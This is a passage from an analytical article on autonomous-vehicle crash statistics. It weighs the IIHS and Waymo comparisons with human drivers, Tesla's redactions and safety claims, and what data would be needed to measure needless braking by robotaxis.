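The overall result depends heavily on which crashes the researchers counted after reading the reports. If they had included only the 25 they were sure about, Waymo's rate would have been 88% below the human one. If they had included all 372 driverless crashes in their sample, it would have been 83% above. Neither extreme is a fair comparison. To make the two rates equal, Waymo would have needed about 203 crashes of this kind, so the researchers would have had to be wrong about 139 (45%) of the 308 they judged too minor, which seems unlikely. As a check,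 they looked for any mention of the police in the reports. The police were involved in 68% of the crashes they had marked yes, 42% of the maybes and 16% of the rest, so their judgements seem reasonable.

The study is weaker as evidence of missed obstacles, because a car could fail to detect many small objects and still do well in the comparison. The study does not count running over small debris or being hit by the arm of a parking gate as a crash, and the low-speed collisions with chains and gates that led to Waymo's 2025 recall would often be too minor to report to the police.

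Some differences between the two groups probably made Waymo's results look better. Nearly half of the 64 cars had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to injure, though this matters less for a count that includes crashes without injuries. The human data also came from wider areas than Waymo served, and the researchers could not adjust for the time of day. The results end in December 2024, before Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways, so they don't cover the closed lanes that its cars entered in 2026.

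In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, concluded that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but called the data system inadequate to monitor a large expansion. The researchers asked for one record per crash, standard descriptions of damage, limits on redaction and monthly mileage from every company. NHTSA had rejected the mileage request two months earlier.

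### Waymo's own figures

Waymo publishes a comparison based on its 271 million driverless miles, more than five times as many as in the IIHS study. It reports 82% fewer crashes with an injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death.

The human benchmark comes from police reports and mileage data for the counties where Waymo operates, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, because crashes are more common in dense parts of a city. It also raises the human injury figures to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported.

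| Crashes with an injury | Expected of human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |

The figures for pedestrians and cyclists are the best statistical evidence that Waymo's cars avoid people, and they are far more informative than the handful of cases in the IIHS study. They do not depend on Waymo's opinion about who was at fault, because the company counts every crash in which its car was in contact with something. But the two studies are not independent, since both use Waymo's mileage and its reports to NHTSA.

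The allowance for unreported crashes is open to objection because it is a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that the true share may vary from place to place. Removing it would reduce the overall difference from 82% to about 74%, so the conclusion would still hold. It would also be unfair to Waymo, because people do leave some injury crashes unreported.

The benchmark is also the average human driver, while Koopman prefers a careful and competent one. Waymo explains that it is measuring its effect on current road safety, and that nobody has data on how many miles sober, attentive people drive.

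Waymo's count leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, such as the collision near the Golden Gate Bridge, because police records do not list vehicles that were not touched among those involved. The company says its figures include the danger of unexpected stops, but they do so only when someone hits the stopped car.

The totals also combine every version of the software, so a recent decline in safety could be hard to notice among hundreds of millions of earlier miles. Waymo does not yet compare deaths separately. At the IIHS rate for human drivers, a fleet would be involved in about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles. A fleet no safer than average would have three or fewer about 15% of the time, so even half the expected number could easily be luck.

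### What the figures imply about excessive braking

The high share of robotaxi crashes that are rear-end collisions, which critics sometimes point out, does not show that the cars brake too much, because the share also rises when other kinds of crash become rarer. The California State Assembly's paper cites research in which rear-end collisions made up 58% of the crashes companies reported to the DMV between 2018 and 2022. In the IIHS study, another vehicle hit the back of the Waymo in 20% of its crashes, compared with 11% for human drivers, but Waymos were hit from behind 40% less often per mile.

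That lower rate is the best direct evidence against the charge of excessive braking, but it is based on only 13 crashes. The interval runs from 0.35 to 1.03, so it includes 1, which would mean that other drivers hit Waymos as often as they hit human-driven cars. A large excess is much harder to reconcile with the data. If other drivers hit Waymos 50% more often than human-driven cars, about 33 crashes would be expected, and the chance of seeing 13 or fewer would be less than 1 in 1,000.

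Waymo's larger dataset has 88 rear-end injury crashes where 169 were expected, a 48% reduction, but the company's record looks less favourable when only crashes in which another driver hit its car are counted. Each rear-end crash between two cars has one that hits and one that is hit, so another driver would have hit the car in about 85 of the 169 expected crashes. In the IIHS study, Waymo was the car in front in 13 of its 15 two-vehicle rear-end crashes. If the same share applies to the 88 injury crashes, other drivers hit Waymos about 76 times, only around 10% less often than expected. Without the allowance for unreported crashes, the expected number falls to about 57, and Waymos would have been hit a third more often than expected.

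This is a rough estimate, because Waymo does not publish the split and some crashes involve more than two vehicles. It suggests that most of the reduction comes from Waymos rarely running into anyone, and that they get hit from behind about as often as other cars.

A similar rate could also hide some harm from needless braking. Suppose a smoothly driven robotaxi would have been hit 60 times over the same distance, because it leaves more room ahead and rarely brakes late. If needless stops caused another 16 crashes, the total would be 76, and the rate would still look similar to that of human drivers. Drivers who recognize a robotaxi may also keep further back, which would hide more of the effect. The statistics make it unlikely that Waymo's braking causes a large increase in crashes, but they don't show how often the cars brake needlessly.

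### Tesla's redactions and safety claims

Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three parts of a crash report confidential: the software version, whether the car was within its permitted operating conditions, and the written narrative. NHTSA tells them to redact no more than necessary. Tesla is the only company that regularly redacts the details of its crashes, according to Senator Markey's office (2026), which released a letter to NHTSA dated 16 June 2026 from Markey and Senator Richard Blumenthal.

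The narrative would explain why a car stopped. Without it, a reader can learn that another car hit a stationary Tesla, but not whether a pedestrian was stepping into the road, as in the Zoox crash in Austin. NHTSA's lawyers can reject a confidentiality claim, and the senators asked why the agency lets Tesla redact so much. NHTSA had written in May that the law prevents it from releasing confidential business information and that it would continue to review what companies redact.

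The letter also summarizes a Reuters investigation of 28 May into Tesla's claims for Full Self-Driving (Supervised). Tesla's finance chief had reportedly called a car using it "10x safer" than a human-driven one, and Musk had shown a chart claiming 85% fewer crashes. The senators described several choices that favour Tesla:

- Tesla counted its own crashes in which an airbag went off, but compared them with national crashes in which a vehicle needed towing, a broader group.
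- It compared its cars with all cars on American roads, which are older on average and lack some modern safety features.
- It counted a crash only if the software was on within five seconds of the impact, whereas NHTSA uses 30 seconds.
- It relied on data that cars send automatically, and a car may send nothing if the crash destroys its transmitter.

Comparing Tesla's airbag crashes with other cars' tow-away crashes can make equally safe cars look different. If airbags go off in half of all tow-away crashes, an exactly average fleet would appear to have 50% fewer crashes, and a claim of 85% fewer would shrink to 70% on a like-for-like basis. Correcting this fault might not eliminate Tesla's advantage, but correcting the others would reduce it further.

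Tesla's window of five seconds before a crash is easier to defend, because NHTSA's 30-second window includes some crashes that the software had nothing to do with. A driver who switches the software off 20 seconds before a crash, for example, may have caused it alone. The longer window is meant to catch crashes in which the software creates a danger and the driver takes over too late. The Bay Bridge pile-up entered the federal record because driver assistance had been on within 30 seconds of the crash, but Tesla would count it only if the system was on in the last five.

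Tesla acknowledges in its safety report that poor mobile coverage or damage to the car can affect its data. Even if these statistics were perfect, they would measure the software together with the driver who corrects it. They would also miss almost all needless braking, since NHTSA identified no collisions when it investigated Tesla's highway slowdowns.

### "Zero notable incidents" in 380,000 miles

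Tesla's claim about its robotaxis is easier to test because no driver was there to prevent mistakes. The driverless service had covered 380,000 miles when Tesla told investors there had been zero notable incidents.

At the human rate in the IIHS study, 4.06 crashes per million miles, an average driver would have about 1.5 crashes over that distance. If crashes happen independently and at a steady rate, a fleet no safer than the average driver would have a 21% chance (e^−1.54) of having none. At Waymo's rate of 1.28, the chance is 61%. Tesla's crash-free record is therefore mild evidence in its favour, since it is about three times as likely at Waymo's rate as at the human rate.

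Much depends on what Tesla means by "notable", which could cover very different numbers of crashes:

| What counts as notable | Rate used, per million miles | Expected in 380,000 miles | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|
| A crash with an injury | 1.49 (human drivers) | 0.6 | 57% |
| A crash that a person would report to the police | 4.06 (human drivers) | 1.5 | 21% |
| Any contact that Waymo had to report before mid-2025 | 7.4 (driverless Waymos) | 2.8 | 6% |

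Tesla's claim would be impressive if "notable incident" covered every scrape, but it would mean little if the term covered only injuries, because most fleets would have none over this distance. The company has reason to prefer the narrower meaning, since it would not have to count a crash that damaged only a fence or a kerb.

The human rates also come from several cities between 2021 and 2024, and Tesla's cars may have driven on easier streets or at quieter times. Outsiders can check NHTSA's records for crashes that Tesla had to report, but they can't check the mileage. Even if the crash count and mileage are both right, zero crashes in 380,000 miles is consistent with a true rate as high as 7.9 per million miles, nearly twice the human rate. Tesla would need to go about 740,000 miles without a police-reportable crash before an average human driver would have only a 5% chance of doing the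 same.

### Why complaints follow publicity

People can complain to NHTSA when a car brakes needlessly, even if it doesn't crash, so complaints include some events that crash reports miss. But the number of complaints depends on both how often cars brake needlessly and how many drivers report it. If cars made 10,000 needless stops a month and one driver in 200 complained, NHTSA would receive 50 complaints. If a news story led one in 50 to complain, it would receive 200, although the cars had not changed.

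Publicity increases complaints because owners learn that sudden braking they had put down to bad luck may be a defect, and that a government agency wants to hear about it. Some also report events from months earlier, which can make the problem look as if it has suddenly become more common. Complaints fall as publicity fades, which is why the drop in Tesla complaints after 2022 was hard to interpret. A growing fleet also produces more complaints, even if each car brakes needlessly on fewer occasions.

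Counts of stalled robotaxis also depend on who notices and reports them. In January 2023, San Francisco's transportation authority cited 911 calls about driverless cars blocking lanes, some for minutes and some for hours. The authority believed the calls covered only a fraction of these stops, because most reported stops happened late at night, when few people were around to notice, and many witnesses would not think to call 911. Before its new rules, the DMV knew of immobilized cars only from social media and the news. A city with busy streets and many active critics would therefore appear to have worse robotaxis than a quiet one.

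Complaints still help investigators discover a fault and learn when it happens. If ten owners independently mention the same bridge, investigators have somewhere to look. To find out whether the fault is becoming more common, they need records that do not depend on people deciding to complain.

### Data that would measure needless braking

Cars already record most of the necessary data. A regulator could measure needless braking by collecting the following from every fleet, including those that carry the public:

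- Every deceleration above a fixed threshold, on streets with low speed limits as well as fast roads, with the peak deceleration and the speed lost.
- What the software was responding to, when the sensors first detected it, and a short video of the road.
- The distance and speed of the vehicle behind, which determine how dangerous the stop was.
- Stops in traffic lanes that ended without human help, including how long they lasted.
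- Mileage by city, type of road and software version.
- Close approaches to people and objects, so that a company could not improve its braking record by letting its cars miss more hazards.

NHTSA's objection to the extra burden would be justified if companies had to write a report on each event. The agency estimates that a crash report takes two hours. If a fleet drove 100 million miles a year and braked hard once every 1,000 miles, its 100,000 reports would take 200,000 hours, about ten times the time NHTSA expects all companies to spend on the whole order. A computer could export the same records automatically, and California already asks for its braking reports in a standard electronic file.

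Somebody would still have to judge which stops were needless, but only for a sample. If independent reviewers watched 400 events chosen at random, they could estimate the needless share to within about five percentage points. The 7,632 hard-braking events that NHTSA analysed in the Cruise case would have been more than enough to supply that sample. Dividing the estimated number of needless stops by mileage would give a rate that regulators could track from one software update to the next.

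Comparing that rate with human drivers' would be harder, because nobody records how often people brake for shadows or misread pedestrians. Researchers could fit cameras and motion sensors to ordinary cars on the same streets and have the same reviewers judge the stops without knowing whether a person or a computer was driving.
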